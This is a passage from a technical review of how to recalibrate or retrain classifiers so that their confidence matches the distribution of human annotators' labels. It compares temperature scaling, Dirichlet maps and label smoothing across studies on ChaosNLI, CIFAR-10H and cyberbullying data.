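These language gaps probably overstate the effect of the labels, because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items as well as different kinds of label. The majority-label temperature was fitted on a separate validation set and the other on half of the ChaosNLI items, and both were tested on the remaining half. The last column suggests that the items matter. If only the labels differed, the majority-label temperature should usually do better on majority-label ECE, but it did worse in five of six rows.

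Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures to the same items, which isolates the effect of the labels. For the two language models, the Brier scores from the two temperatures differ by 0.017 and 0.020, about a quarter of Dogah's average difference. For images, they differ by 0.002 and 0.004, which agrees with Dogah's results.

Dogah also reports that the gap grows with model size, both for images and for the SNLI pairs. The evidence is slight. For images, the gap rises only from 0.002 to 0.003. For the SNLI pairs, the largest model was also much less accurate than the other two. On the MNLI pairs the order is reversed. Dogah sets that result aside because the models were right only 50–53% of the time, but BERT-large was hardly more accurate on SNLI.

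### Fitting the temperature to people's answers

The simplest fix is to record the share of annotators who chose each label for every held-out item, then pick the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy against those shares. The model stays the same, and the same search still fits a single parameter.

Recalibrating a finished model predates the recent debate. In *Distributed NLI*, Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) trained RoBERTa-Large on ordinary labels for sentence pairs, then fitted temperatures to small samples from ChaosNLI. The table shows the KL divergence from the human distributions on the remaining items, averaged over ten training runs.

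| Labels used to fit the temperature | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.466 | 0.802 |
| Majority labels of 100 items | 0.367 | 0.370 |
| Human distributions of 10 items | 0.198 | 0.194 |
| Human distributions of 100 items | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Human distributions of the test items | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| *Estimated human performance* | *0.041* | *0.038* |

For fitting the temperature, ten items with full distributions were far more useful than 100 with majority labels. Using 100 items with full distributions worked as well as fitting the temperature to the test set itself, so collecting more would not have helped. On a third task, where annotators choose the more plausible of two explanations, majority labels did almost as well as distributions (0.163 against 0.162).

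The table also shows that even the best single temperature leaves about four times the divergence estimated for people. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, 33% of annotators chose entailment, 66% neutral and 1% contradiction. The recalibrated model predicted 31%, 59% and 10%. It matched the real disagreement quite well but gave a tenth of its probability to an answer that almost nobody chose.

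### One annotation per item

A developer who lacks full distributions can fit the temperature to one randomly chosen annotator's label for each held-out item. The expected loss is the same as with full distributions, for the reason given earlier, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found the same equivalence in training. Single labels are noisy, but the noise averages out over the calibration set, and the developer has to estimate only one number from it. On CIFAR-10H, with 5,000 calibration images, repeating the random draw changed the fitted temperature by only about 1%.

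The table below shows how Tao and colleagues' results for this method compare with those for the others on the two datasets with real annotations. They split each dataset in half, fitted the corrections on one half and measured true-label ECE (in %) on the other. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The last three methods are explained after the table.

| Correction and its calibration target | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 |
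|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Temperature, human distributions | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Temperature, one random annotation | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Dirichlet, human distributions | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Dirichlet, majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature, smoothed majority labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |

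In all eight combinations of model and dataset, including four with medical images, using single annotations came within 0.6 percentage points of using full distributions. Bisharat and colleagues likewise found that a correction fitted to one label per comment did as well as one fitted to five. On ChaosNLI, single annotations gave slightly better results than distributions. Tao and colleagues think the noise may prevent overfitting, but chance is a simpler explanation. With about 1,560 test items in at most ten confidence bins, randomness in the test labels alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of 2–3%. Differences between scores of 2.6% and 3.2% are therefore weak evidence about which method is best.

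The single label must come from a randomly chosen annotator, so a dataset that publishes only majority labels is unsuitable. Tao and colleagues also varied the number of annotators per CIFAR-10H image and found that the temperature fitted to majority labels became worse as the number grew, as one would expect if larger panels produce more extreme majority labels.

Conformal prediction, a related method, has the same fault and can be fixed the same way. It outputs a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) points out that if the held-out labels come from a vote, this guarantee covers only the voted label. In its experiments, the sets left out critical medical conditions too often. The paper proposes drawing several labels for each held-out item from the experts' distribution and calibrating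 on those.

### Dirichlet calibration

A single temperature treats all classes alike. If a model gives too much probability to "contradiction" on most items, no temperature can correct that without also changing the balance between the other labels. Dirichlet calibration, which *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) introduced, is more flexible. It takes the logarithms of the model's probabilities, multiplies them by a matrix $W$, adds an offset $b$ for each class, and applies softmax:

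$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(W \log p + b)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case where $W$ has $1/T$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every offset is zero. The off-diagonal entries let the probability of one class affect the corrected probability of another, and the offsets make a class more or less likely on every item. For the example item at $T = 2$, subtracting 1 from the halved logit for contradiction changes the predicted percentages from 63 / 23 / 14 to 69 / 25 / 6.

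The method has as many parameters as matrix scaling and can also overfit small datasets (*Classifier Calibration*, 2021). The usual safeguard is a penalty on the offsets and the off-diagonal entries of $W$, which keeps the correction close to separate adjustments for each class. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, the map learned for many networks was very close to temperature scaling.

Tao and colleagues apply this kind of map directly to the logits and fit it to human distributions. The map had the lowest cross-entropy, or tied for the lowest, in all eight of their settings. Its benefit over a distribution-fitted temperature is clearest in the labels below the top one. For RoBERTa-Large, switching from the temperature to the map hardly changed true-label ECE, but it lowered ECE averaged over all three classes from 4.62% to 2.03% and cross-entropy from 0.862 to 0.839.

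### Flexibility with the wrong target

More flexible corrections fitted to the same majority labels usually did worse than ordinary temperature scaling, which suggests that having only one parameter was not why it failed. Dirichlet calibration on majority labels has a higher true-label ECE than a single temperature in every column of the table, and it was worse in seven of the eight settings overall. Tao and colleagues also tried a correction that sets a separate temperature for each item, based on features such as the model's confidence and the margin between its top two labels. When fitted to majority labels, it was worse than a single temperature in all eight settings.

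A flexible correction fits its target more closely, whatever that target is. Suppose a model produces the same logits for a large group of items, and annotators split 70/30 in favour of the same label on each one. The correction with the lowest loss against majority labels gives that label 100%. A single temperature shared with other items may be too inflexible to reach 100%, which limits this error. Enlarging the calibration set left the true-label ECE flat for the temperature fitted to majority labels, while on CIFAR-10H about 250 images were enough to stabilise the temperature fitted to the annotators' label distributions.

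Tao and colleagues conclude that calibration is limited by the labels used to fit the correction, not by the correction's flexibility. This is right for overall confidence but too strong as a general claim. They write that Dirichlet calibration on majority labels is consistently worse than temperature scaling on both ECE and the Brier score, but in their results it has the better Brier score in five of eight settings. Majority labels still contain information about which classes a model confuses, and a flexible correction can use that information even if it leaves the model overconfident.

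How much the target seems to matter also depends on the measure. For RoBERTa-Large, fitting the temperature to label distributions instead of majority labels removes more than two thirds of the true-label ECE that remains after ordinary temperature scaling. But ordinary scaling already achieves 87% of the Brier score improvement and 95% of the cross-entropy improvement that come from fitting to distributions. These scores respond weakly to a small error in overall confidence, since an error of 0.07 adds only about 0.005 when squared, and most of what remains comes from errors on individual items.

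The Brier scores cannot be read as distances from the human distributions, although the paper defines them that way. RoBERTa-Large's best score is 0.509, while a model that always predicted one third for each label would have a squared distance below 0.34. The published scores probably compare predictions with single sampled labels, which would add the same expected amount to every method's score and leave the differences between methods unchanged.

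Zhou and colleagues found a much larger effect of the target than Tao and colleagues did, using the same type of model and the same dataset. Zhou and colleagues' KL divergence was 0.18–0.19 higher with majority labels than with distributions, whereas Tao and colleagues' cross-entropy was only 0.024 higher. The two differences are directly comparable. Part of the discrepancy may be because Zhou and colleagues used only 100 calibration items, and a temperature fitted to so few majority labels depends heavily on the handful of items that the model gets badly wrong.

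### Using majority labels alone

Many developers have only majority labels. For them, Tao and colleagues propose label-smooth temperature scaling, which uses the model's uncertainty to estimate how much people disagree.

1. For each of the $n$ held-out items, take the probability $p_{i,y_i}$ that the uncorrected model gives to the majority label $y_i$.
2. Compute the average shortfall from certainty, $\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - p_{i,y_i})$.
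3. Replace each majority label with a softer target that gives it $1 - \bar\varepsilon + \bar\varepsilon/K$ and every other label $\bar\varepsilon/K$.
4. Fit one temperature to these targets.

If the average shortfall is 0.2 and there are three labels, the target is about 87% for the majority label and 7% for each of the others. The method reduced true-label ECE in all eight settings, by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The reductions were 47% to 77% on the two datasets with real annotations.

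The method succeeds even though Cheng and colleagues proved that majority labels alone cannot determine how certain a model should be. It fills the gap by assuming that the model's average doubt about the majority label is close to the average share of people who reject that label. There is no general reason for the two to match. A very overconfident model gives the majority label nearly 100% when it is right and nearly 0% when it is wrong, so $\bar\varepsilon$ is close to its error rate. As the model becomes more accurate, this estimate shrinks, even though people disagree as much as before.

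The CIFAR-10H results fit this explanation. The vision transformer was more accurate than the ResNet (98.1% against 97.3%), and its temperature was further below the one fitted to the human distributions (2.76 against 3.07). On skin images, the method made the opposite error with a vision transformer, producing a temperature of 3.98 when the one fitted to the distributions was 2.68. True-label ECE was 15.5% with the method's temperature, 17.0% with ordinary temperature scaling and 7.1% with the distribution-fitted temperature.

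Guessing the amount of smoothing can do more harm than good. A fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 raised the ResNet's true-label ECE on CIFAR-10H from 3.9% to 7.4%. Setting $\varepsilon$ separately for each item from the model's entropy worked well for RoBERTa-Large but left DeBERTa-v3 at 8.6%, compared with 2.7% for the average. A model's uncertainty about an item can be a very poor guide to people's uncertainty about it. In Bisharat and colleagues' study, model uncertainty identified contested comments barely better than chance. One random annotation for each of a few hundred items would remove the need to guess.

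### Limits of the evidence

Tao and colleagues simulated several doctors per image in half of their settings, because their two collections of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, come with only one diagnosis per image. For each ISIC image, they drew nine opinions from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. Every image diagnosed as melanoma therefore has the same underlying distribution, with 73% of opinions for melanoma and 14% for an ordinary mole, whether the picture is clear or doubtful.

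The simulated doctors' disagreement depends only on the class, so this design suits corrections that work class by class but cannot test whether a correction handles an unusually ambiguous image. Tao and colleagues report their largest reduction for Dirichlet calibration, 87%, on these simulated opinions, though the reductions of 71–84% on real annotations are nearly as large. The ISIC results also suggest that a single temperature may not be enough. For one of the two networks, even a temperature fitted to the test distributions left a true-label ECE of 9.6%.

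A fitted temperature also depends on the items used to fit it. The high temperatures fitted on ChaosNLI's contested pairs would probably make a model too uncertain on ordinary sentence pairs. Dogah's results suggest that a temperature fitted on less contested items leaves a model too confident on more contested ones. There is still some evidence that the correction transfers. Zhou and colleagues applied their ChaosNLI temperatures to 297 pairs from other sources and reduced KL divergence from 0.67 to 0.29. Even so, developers should take calibration items from the material the model will handle.

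The main omission in these studies is a comparison with retraining. Tao and colleagues regard training methods as a separate matter and tested none, and Dogah's models all learned from single labels. Their results show that human distributions are a better calibration target than majority labels, but retraining could still work better than recalibration. Recalibration also saves fewer labels than it first appears to, because one random annotation per item can serve for training as well as for calibration. It does reduce the number of items that need new labels, and it avoids the training run. Once the researchers had stored the logits, every correction took less than a minute on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning an image network took about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. The difference would be much greater for larger models.

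Zhou and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They used a recalibrated model to assign a distribution to each of more than 900,000 training pairs, then trained a new model on those distributions. The new model's KL divergence was 0.180 on the SNLI pairs and 0.188 on the MNLI pairs, no better than the 0.173 and 0.187 from recalibration alone. But the new labels came from the recalibrated model, so they added no information about what people think of each pair, and supporters of retraining expect that information to help.

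## The view that the pooled distribution is the wrong target

Retraining and recalibration usually both aim to match the share of all annotators who chose each label. Some researchers doubt that this pooled distribution is worth matching. It can include careless or biased answers, and it doesn't show who disagrees with whom. Some tasks also have a written rule that determines the answer regardless of people's opinions.

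### Careless and biased annotators

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from mistakes, and signal if annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience. A pooled distribution contains both. If 10% of answers are random choices among three labels, an item on which every attentive annotator chooses entailment splits about 93 / 3 / 3, and a model that matches this split reproduces the careless answers.

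Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, tested whether a model can learn to adjust for such differences. They trained models on label distributions from five datasets and added a small second network that reads each item and computes temperatures for it. The model multiplies its logits by these temperatures, so low values soften the prediction. Both networks learn together and the temperatures vary between items, so this is not post-hoc calibration. The temperatures can also change which class the model predicts.

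| Dataset and main source of disagreement | Training items | Accuracy without and with temperatures | Cross-entropy without and with temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe, outdoor photographs: overlapping labels | 8,882 | 84.97% → 86.29% | 1.671 → 1.656 |
| POS, word classes in tweets: ambiguous language | about 12,000 | 79.96% → 80.01% | 1.268 → 1.547 |
| PDIS, whether a text has mentioned something before: ambiguity and carelessness | about 86,900 | 92.95% → 93.00% | 0.467 → 0.395 |
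| CIFAR-10H: blurry photographs | about 7,000 | 66.58% → 63.89% | 1.109 → 1.223 |
| ArMIS, misogyny in Arabic tweets: differing views | 674 | 77.79% → 76.83% | 0.586 → 0.636 |

The temperatures improved accuracy on LabelMe, where annotators had to pick one label even if a photograph showed both "inside city" and "tall building". They made both measures worse on ArMIS, where a liberal, a moderate and a conservative annotator judged every tweet. Uma and colleagues suggest that the method suits disagreement that resembles random noise, but not disagreement that depends on who the annotators are.

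The evidence for this explanation is weak. The method also failed on CIFAR-10H, where the annotators' opinions hardly matter. The two datasets on which both measures worsened have the smallest training sets, so the extra network may have overfitted. The results also do not count against label distributions as a target. On ArMIS, the model trained on plain distributions did better, and the comparison included no model trained on majority labels.

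One reply to the objection is to remove careless answers before pooling the rest. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this with a statistical model that assumes each group of annotators, such as women or men, has one true label per item. The model treats each answer as either the group's label or careless, and estimates how often each person answers carelessly. In simulations with 150 annotators, these estimates correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one true label for everyone. Small groups need many more annotations per item. With five, the method recovered 92% of the labels of a group that made up 30% of the annotators, but a group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15 for the same accuracy.

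Models trained on the cleaned labels matched each group's answers better than models trained on all the labels on real ratings of politeness, but there was no significant difference on offensiveness. The method also treats anyone who sincerely disagrees with their own group as careless, which is a serious flaw on a subjective task. Bisharat and colleagues kept every label in their cyberbullying study because filtering would impose a view about whose judgments are valid.

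Carelessness cannot explain all disagreement. The 100 people who judged ChaosNLI's parachute item split evenly between entailment and neutral, and nobody chose contradiction. If 10% of them had answered at random, about three would have chosen it.

### Differences between groups

Suppose that half of the annotators are men and half are women, and that 60% of all annotators call a comment ironic. The pooled distribution is the same whether 60% of each group called it ironic or 80% of the men and 40% of the women did.

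Bisharat and colleagues examined this problem with EPIC, a collection of short online exchanges that annotators labelled as ironic or not. EPIC also records each annotator's gender. Men and women found irony about equally often (32.3% and 30.4% of the time), but their majority labels differed on 26% of the items. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a majority among a few people can easily flip. The researchers trained models on everyone's labels and compared the predictions with each gender's label distribution, using the soft Brier score (lower is better).

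| Model | Men's labels | Women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| The same model after recalibration to label distributions | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both remedies brought the predictions closer to both groups, and training on distributions was slightly but significantly better than recalibration for each group. The gap between the groups did not narrow. It was 0.037 after recalibration and 0.038 after training on distributions, a difference well within the margin of error.

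A short calculation shows what a single prediction can and cannot do. Let $a$ be the share of annotators who are men, $m$ and $w$ the distributions of men's and women's labels on an item, and $h = am + (1-a)w$ the pooled distribution. For any prediction $p$, the average squared distance from the two groups is

$$a\lVert p-m\rVert^2 + (1-a)\lVert p-w\rVert^2 = \lVert p-h\rVert^2 + a(1-a)\lVert m-w\rVert^2$$

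The last term does not depend on the prediction, so matching the pooled distribution gives the lowest average error, but some error remains wherever the groups differ. If 80% of men and 40% of women call a comment ironic, and there are equally many of each, the best single prediction is 60%, with a squared distance of 0.08 from each group. Lowering the prediction to 50% reduces the squared distance to 0.02 for women but raises it to 0.18 for men. A single prediction could narrow a gap by favouring one group, but it can't match both.

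The calculation does not explain why the scores were worse for women, because the pooled distribution is equally far from both groups when each supplies the same number of labels. Men may have supplied more of the labels, or the women's labels may have contained more sampling noise. On an item that 30% of people call ironic, sampling noise adds 0.21 to the score of a group with two annotators and 0.14 to that of a group with three. The difference of 0.07 is almost twice the observed gap. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge that sampling noise could account for part of the gap, so it is not clear that the models represented women's judgments less well.

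### Predicting individual annotators

A model can show who disagrees by predicting each annotator's label separately. The competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* included this task as well as the prediction of pooled distributions. The three teams that ranked highest overall at predicting distributions all predicted individual annotators' labels first and then combined those predictions.

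Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the entry that came second. It needs no training:

1. Select ten items that a particular annotator has already labelled.
2. Show these items and labels to a large language model, and ask how the same annotator would label a new item.
3. Repeat this for every annotator of the new item.
4. Use the share of predicted labels in each class as the distribution.

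The method worked well on pairs of questions that four people had rated for similarity on a scale from −5 to 5. With GPT-4o, the average error was 13% of the scale's range, compared with 36% for always predicting the most frequent rating. The model also reproduced one annotator's habit of rating unrelated questions 0 rather than negatively. On irony in nine languages, the method's error rate was 30.0%, barely below the 31.6% baseline of always predicting the most frequent label. The winning team's error rate was 28.9%, and no other team beat the baseline significantly. Ten yes/no labels may reveal much less about a person than ten ratings on an 11-point scale.

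Step 4 can also reintroduce the problem with majority votes. Ignatev and colleagues had the language model give its most probable answer each time. If each of five annotators has a 70% chance of calling a comment ironic, the most probable answer is "ironic" for all five, and the pooled prediction is 100%. Averaging the five probabilities would give the correct 70%. This may be one reason their models often predicted unanimity on items that looked straightforward but divided the annotators.

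Modelling individual annotators requires several labels from each person and a record of who gave each label. The irony data contain about 94,300 labels from 506 people, or 186 per person on average, but many datasets include only the number of votes for each label. Plank has urged researchers to release the individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset. The competition tested predictions only for annotators whose earlier labels the teams had seen, so its results do not show how well such models predict the labels of new annotators.

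If only the pooled distribution matters, information about annotators may be unnecessary. On the irony data, a team that used none tied for first place at predicting distributions.

### Sets of reward functions

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train on people's preferences between two replies. They usually fit a reward function that scores each reply, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. If 62% of people prefer reply A and 38% prefer reply B, a single function still has to rank one above the other.

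Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the functions that score A higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer A. Two functions with weights of 0.62 and 0.38 would match the pair above, but the same functions and weights must also match every other pair. They prove that the number of functions required for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are.

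The researchers build such a set by training one function on the vote shares, training the next on the remaining error, and adjusting all the weights after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions had a lower error than any single function could achieve if it gave all its weight to one reply in each pair. That standard is easy to beat. A single model can also predict 62% if it converts the difference between two scores into a probability, but the comparison does not include such a model. The better argument for a set is that each function represents a consistent point of view, which a developer can use to train a separate version of the chatbot.

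The method needs several votes on each pair of replies. It does not need a record of who cast them, but without one it cannot recover the real groups. Suppose people split evenly on two pairs. The vote shares would be the same whether the same half preferred A both times or the two choices were unrelated. The functions therefore represent possible points of view, which may not match those of actual groups. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that reflects how opinion divides.

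### Opinions and rules

A social media company that enforces a hate speech policy needs to know whether a post breaks the policy, and users' opinions of the post do not settle that. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks for annotators' own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply written guidelines. Disagreement is a finding in descriptive annotation, but in prescriptive annotation it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

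Three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The split of votes on a tweet thus depends heavily on the instructions. Majority vote also becomes useful when annotators apply a rule, because the sharpening that would distort a record of opinions now removes mistakes. If each of five people independently applies the rule correctly 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time.

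A small change in the question can alter the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote rules about clothing, school meals, dogs and online comments, each of which prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants judged whether an item broke the rule. Others judged only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any of them was. The second method produced more violations, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Counting a violation for any one feature lets false alarms add up, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because participants also reported 11 of the 12 features more often when they were not judging a violation. Models trained on the answers about features predicted too many violations in all four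 settings. A model can therefore match a pooled distribution perfectly and still be wrong if the annotators answered a different question from the one the model is meant to answer.

Supporters of label distributions can reply that rules rarely settle every case. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgment. Bisharat and colleagues gave annotators a rubric for the severity of cyberbullying, but the annotators were still rarely unanimous. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to the subjectivity of the task and not to vague instructions. However, their rubric had only a short description and one example for each level. In the experiment on tweets, a similarly short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions did, so more detailed guidelines might have removed much of the disagreement about cyberbullying.

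When a rule settles the answer, the calibration target should be that answer, not the vote share. Ordinary temperature scaling is then appropriate, provided that experts have carefully labelled the held-out items. Research on crowdsourced labels with reference answers suggests that a model fitted to vote shares would tend to be too uncertain.

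## How much retraining adds once a model is recalibrated

Retraining a model on human label distributions and recalibrating a finished model both reduce overconfidence, so one cannot simply add their gains. To measure what retraining adds after recalibration, researchers have to apply the same correction to a model trained on majority labels and a model trained on human label distributions, then score both on the same items. Few studies include both methods, and most of those corrected the two models differently.

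### An early comparison on sentence pairs

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, tried both recalibration and retraining on ChaosNLI. They first trained RoBERTa on ordinary inference data with one label per sentence pair. To recalibrate it, they chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy matched the annotators' (1.75 for the SNLI pairs and 2 for the MNLI pairs). To retrain it, they replaced 10,000 of the single-label pairs with 1,000 ChaosNLI pairs that had ten labels each, keeping the total number of annotations the same. They fine-tuned the model on those 1,000 pairs last. They also combined retraining with prediction smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the top label and spreads it equally over all the labels.

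| Model | KL divergence, SNLI | Entropy, SNLI | KL divergence, MNLI | Entropy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 0.548 | 0.345 | 0.799 | 0.414 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.281 | 0.569 | 0.324 | 0.720 |
| Fine-tuned on ten labels per pair | 0.203 | 0.649 | 0.179 | 0.889 |
| Fine-tuned, then smoothed | 0.196 | 0.773 | 0.189 | 0.977 |
| *Annotators* | | *0.563* | | *0.732* |

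Retraining beat temperature scaling on both SNLI and MNLI. Smoothing the retrained model then helped slightly on SNLI but hurt slightly on MNLI. Zhang and colleagues called these results mixed and suggested that "calibration is not needed when you have multi-annotated examples".

The experiment is a weak test of that suggestion because smoothing can only make predictions less certain, and the retrained model was already less certain than the annotators on average. A fitted temperature could have raised or lowered the model's certainty, but the researchers did not apply one to the retrained model.

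The way Zhang and colleagues chose the temperature also limited how much recalibration helped. Suppose everyone chooses entailment for one pair and everyone chooses contradiction for another. A model that cannot tell the pairs apart does best to predict 50/50 for both, although the annotators' entropy is zero. An imperfect model should therefore be more uncertain than people are, and a temperature that only matches the annotators' average entropy is too low. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that smoothing the SNLI predictions well beyond the point where the entropies matched reduced KL divergence further.

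Zhou and colleagues fitted the temperature directly to annotators' distributions and, without retraining, reached a KL divergence of 0.173 on SNLI and 0.187 on MNLI, about as good as the retrained model in the table. The comparison is rough because they used a larger RoBERTa and different test pairs. Still, much of retraining's apparent advantage in KL divergence may come from comparing it with a model whose temperature was badly chosen.

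Retraining also made the model more accurate, which temperature scaling cannot do. Agreement with the majority of the 100 annotators rose from 71% to 74% on SNLI and from 60% to 69% on MNLI. Part of this gain may come from training on contested pairs, because the fine-tuning and test pairs came from the same collection.

A uniform correction such as smoothing also overstates how often annotators split between entailment and contradiction. They rarely do, and the smaller of those two shares averages 0.03. Smoothing raised the model's average for that share from 0.02 to 0.06, while retraining raised it only to 0.04. A correction that treats the classes differently might avoid this problem, but the study did not include one.

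*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021), an expanded version of the study, shows that retraining need not start from scratch. With a budget of 150,000 annotations, a model trained on single labels had a KL divergence of 0.572 on the MNLI pairs. Mixing in 500 pairs with ten labels each reduced it to 0.370. Training on the single-label pairs first and then fine-tuning on the 500 reduced it to 0.216. Retraining can thus be a short extra stage on a few hundred items, which narrows the difference in effort between retraining and recalibration.

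### The full comparison on cyberbullying

Bisharat and colleagues designed their study of Instagram comments to separate the effects of the two remedies. On each of the 9,553 comments, the five annotators gave one level of severity (mild, moderate or severe) more votes than any other, but they were unanimous on only 4.1%. The researchers dropped any votes for "not cyberbullying", which left some comments with only three or four severity votes.

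Their two main models differ only in the training target, which is majority labels for one and annotators' label distributions for the other. Both use DeBERTa-v3-base with the same training settings. Each takes a comment and the five comments before it as input and makes two yes/no predictions, whether the comment is worse than mild and whether it is severe. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested models on each part after training them on the other nine. They kept each thread within a single part, so no model was tested on a thread it had been trained on.

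The researchers then applied the same correction to both models, a Dirichlet calibration map with 12 parameters. They fitted it to the label distributions of the training comments, using predictions from models that had not trained on those comments. They also fitted simpler corrections for the majority-trained model. The table gives soft Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Correction and its calibration target | Trained on majority labels | Trained on human distributions |
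|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.155 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 0.182 | |
| 12-parameter map, majority labels | 0.164 | |
| Temperature, human distributions | 0.161 | |
| 12-parameter map, human distributions | 0.144 | 0.137 |

The map fitted to human distributions improved the score of the majority-trained model by 0.150, but that of the distribution-trained model by only 0.018. Likewise, training on distributions instead of majority labels improved the score by 0.139 without recalibration and by only 0.007 with it. Either method leaves little for the other to improve because both mainly reduce the same overconfidence.

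Recalibration alone also scored better than retraining alone, at 0.144 against 0.155. The two tied at 0.233 on total variation distance. A developer who could apply only one of them to this dataset would therefore do at least as well on both measures by recalibrating.

The small advantage that retraining keeps is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.010. When training was repeated with five random seeds, the distribution-trained model scored better every time, by 0.009 on average. The advantage was also 0.009 when the models were scored against one label per comment that had been hidden from both training and calibration, and it appeared in all ten parts of the data.

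### What the correction needs

For the majority-trained model, fitting the correction to human distributions instead of majority labels lowers the Brier score by about 0.02, whether the correction is a temperature or a map. Replacing the temperature with the map lowers the score by slightly less than 0.02 with either set of labels. The choice of labels and the form of the correction therefore matter about equally for this model, and their benefits add up.

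Bisharat and colleagues instead attribute most of the benefit of human distributions to the map's 12 parameters. They base this on comparing a temperature fitted to distributions (0.161) with a map fitted to majority labels (0.164), but that comparison changes both the labels and the form of the correction. More parameters do not help further, since a small network with about a thousand reached only 0.143.

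The map is also much better than temperature scaling when a developer has only majority labels. In Tao and colleagues' results, too, the map often had the better Brier score, although it usually left the model more overconfident.

One correction uses only the label that the majority-trained model predicts. It replaces each prediction with the average human distribution for that label, so every comment the model labels "mild" gets the same three probabilities. This table of three fixed distributions scored 0.154, about the same as the distribution-trained model without a correction. The full map, which also uses the model's confidence, was better by only 0.010.

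This limits how far the result extends to other tasks. If predictions for individual comments are hardly better than three averages, retraining has little to improve. The text may contain few clues about how annotators will split, or the models may have failed to learn them. Retraining could add more on tasks where disagreement is easier to predict from the input.

### Softer labels without more annotation

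Training on the distribution of annotators' labels could help because the model learns how annotators split on each comment, or because its targets are less extreme. Bisharat and colleagues tested these explanations with two methods that soften majority labels by a fixed rule. Label smoothing moved 10% of the probability from the majority label to other levels. SORD spread probability around the majority label and gave less to more distant levels, so "mild" became about 67% mild, 24% moderate and 9% severe.

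| Training target | Before the map | After the map | Gain from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.294 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| Label smoothing | 0.271 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
| SORD | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.024 |
| Human distributions | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.018 |
| Human distributions, standard classifier | 0.157 | 0.136 | 0.021 |

Without a correction, SORD improves the model about nine tenths as much as distribution training does, although it ignores how annotators split on each comment. Comparing a distribution-trained model only with an uncorrected majority-trained one can therefore make a gain that comes mostly from softer targets look like a benefit of training on annotators' disagreement.

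After recalibration, the three models trained on majority labels in some form are practically equal, and distribution training is about 0.006 better than SORD and label smoothing. This difference is the best estimate of how much annotators' individual splits add to training on this dataset. The last row of the table comes from an ordinary three-class classifier trained with KL divergence, so the benefit does not depend on breaking the task into two yes/no predictions.

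### How much room was left

Bisharat and colleagues compare the scores with a noise floor of 0.069, the score they expect from a perfect model given that each comment has only a few labels. The temperature fitted to majority labels closes 50% of the gap between the uncorrected model and this floor. The map fitted to distributions closes 67%, and adding distribution training raises this to 70%. Retraining thus removes about a tenth of the gap that remains after recalibration.

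The true floor is probably higher. The estimate treats the observed votes as the annotators' true distribution, which makes five labels look less noisy than they are. Correcting for this raises the floor to about 0.086. The estimate also assumes five severity labels per comment, but at least a fifth of the comments had fewer. In the study's table of vote patterns, 20.4% of comments had no level with more than two votes. With five votes across three levels, that would require a 2–2–1 tie, and the study excluded ties, so these comments must have had three or four severity labels.

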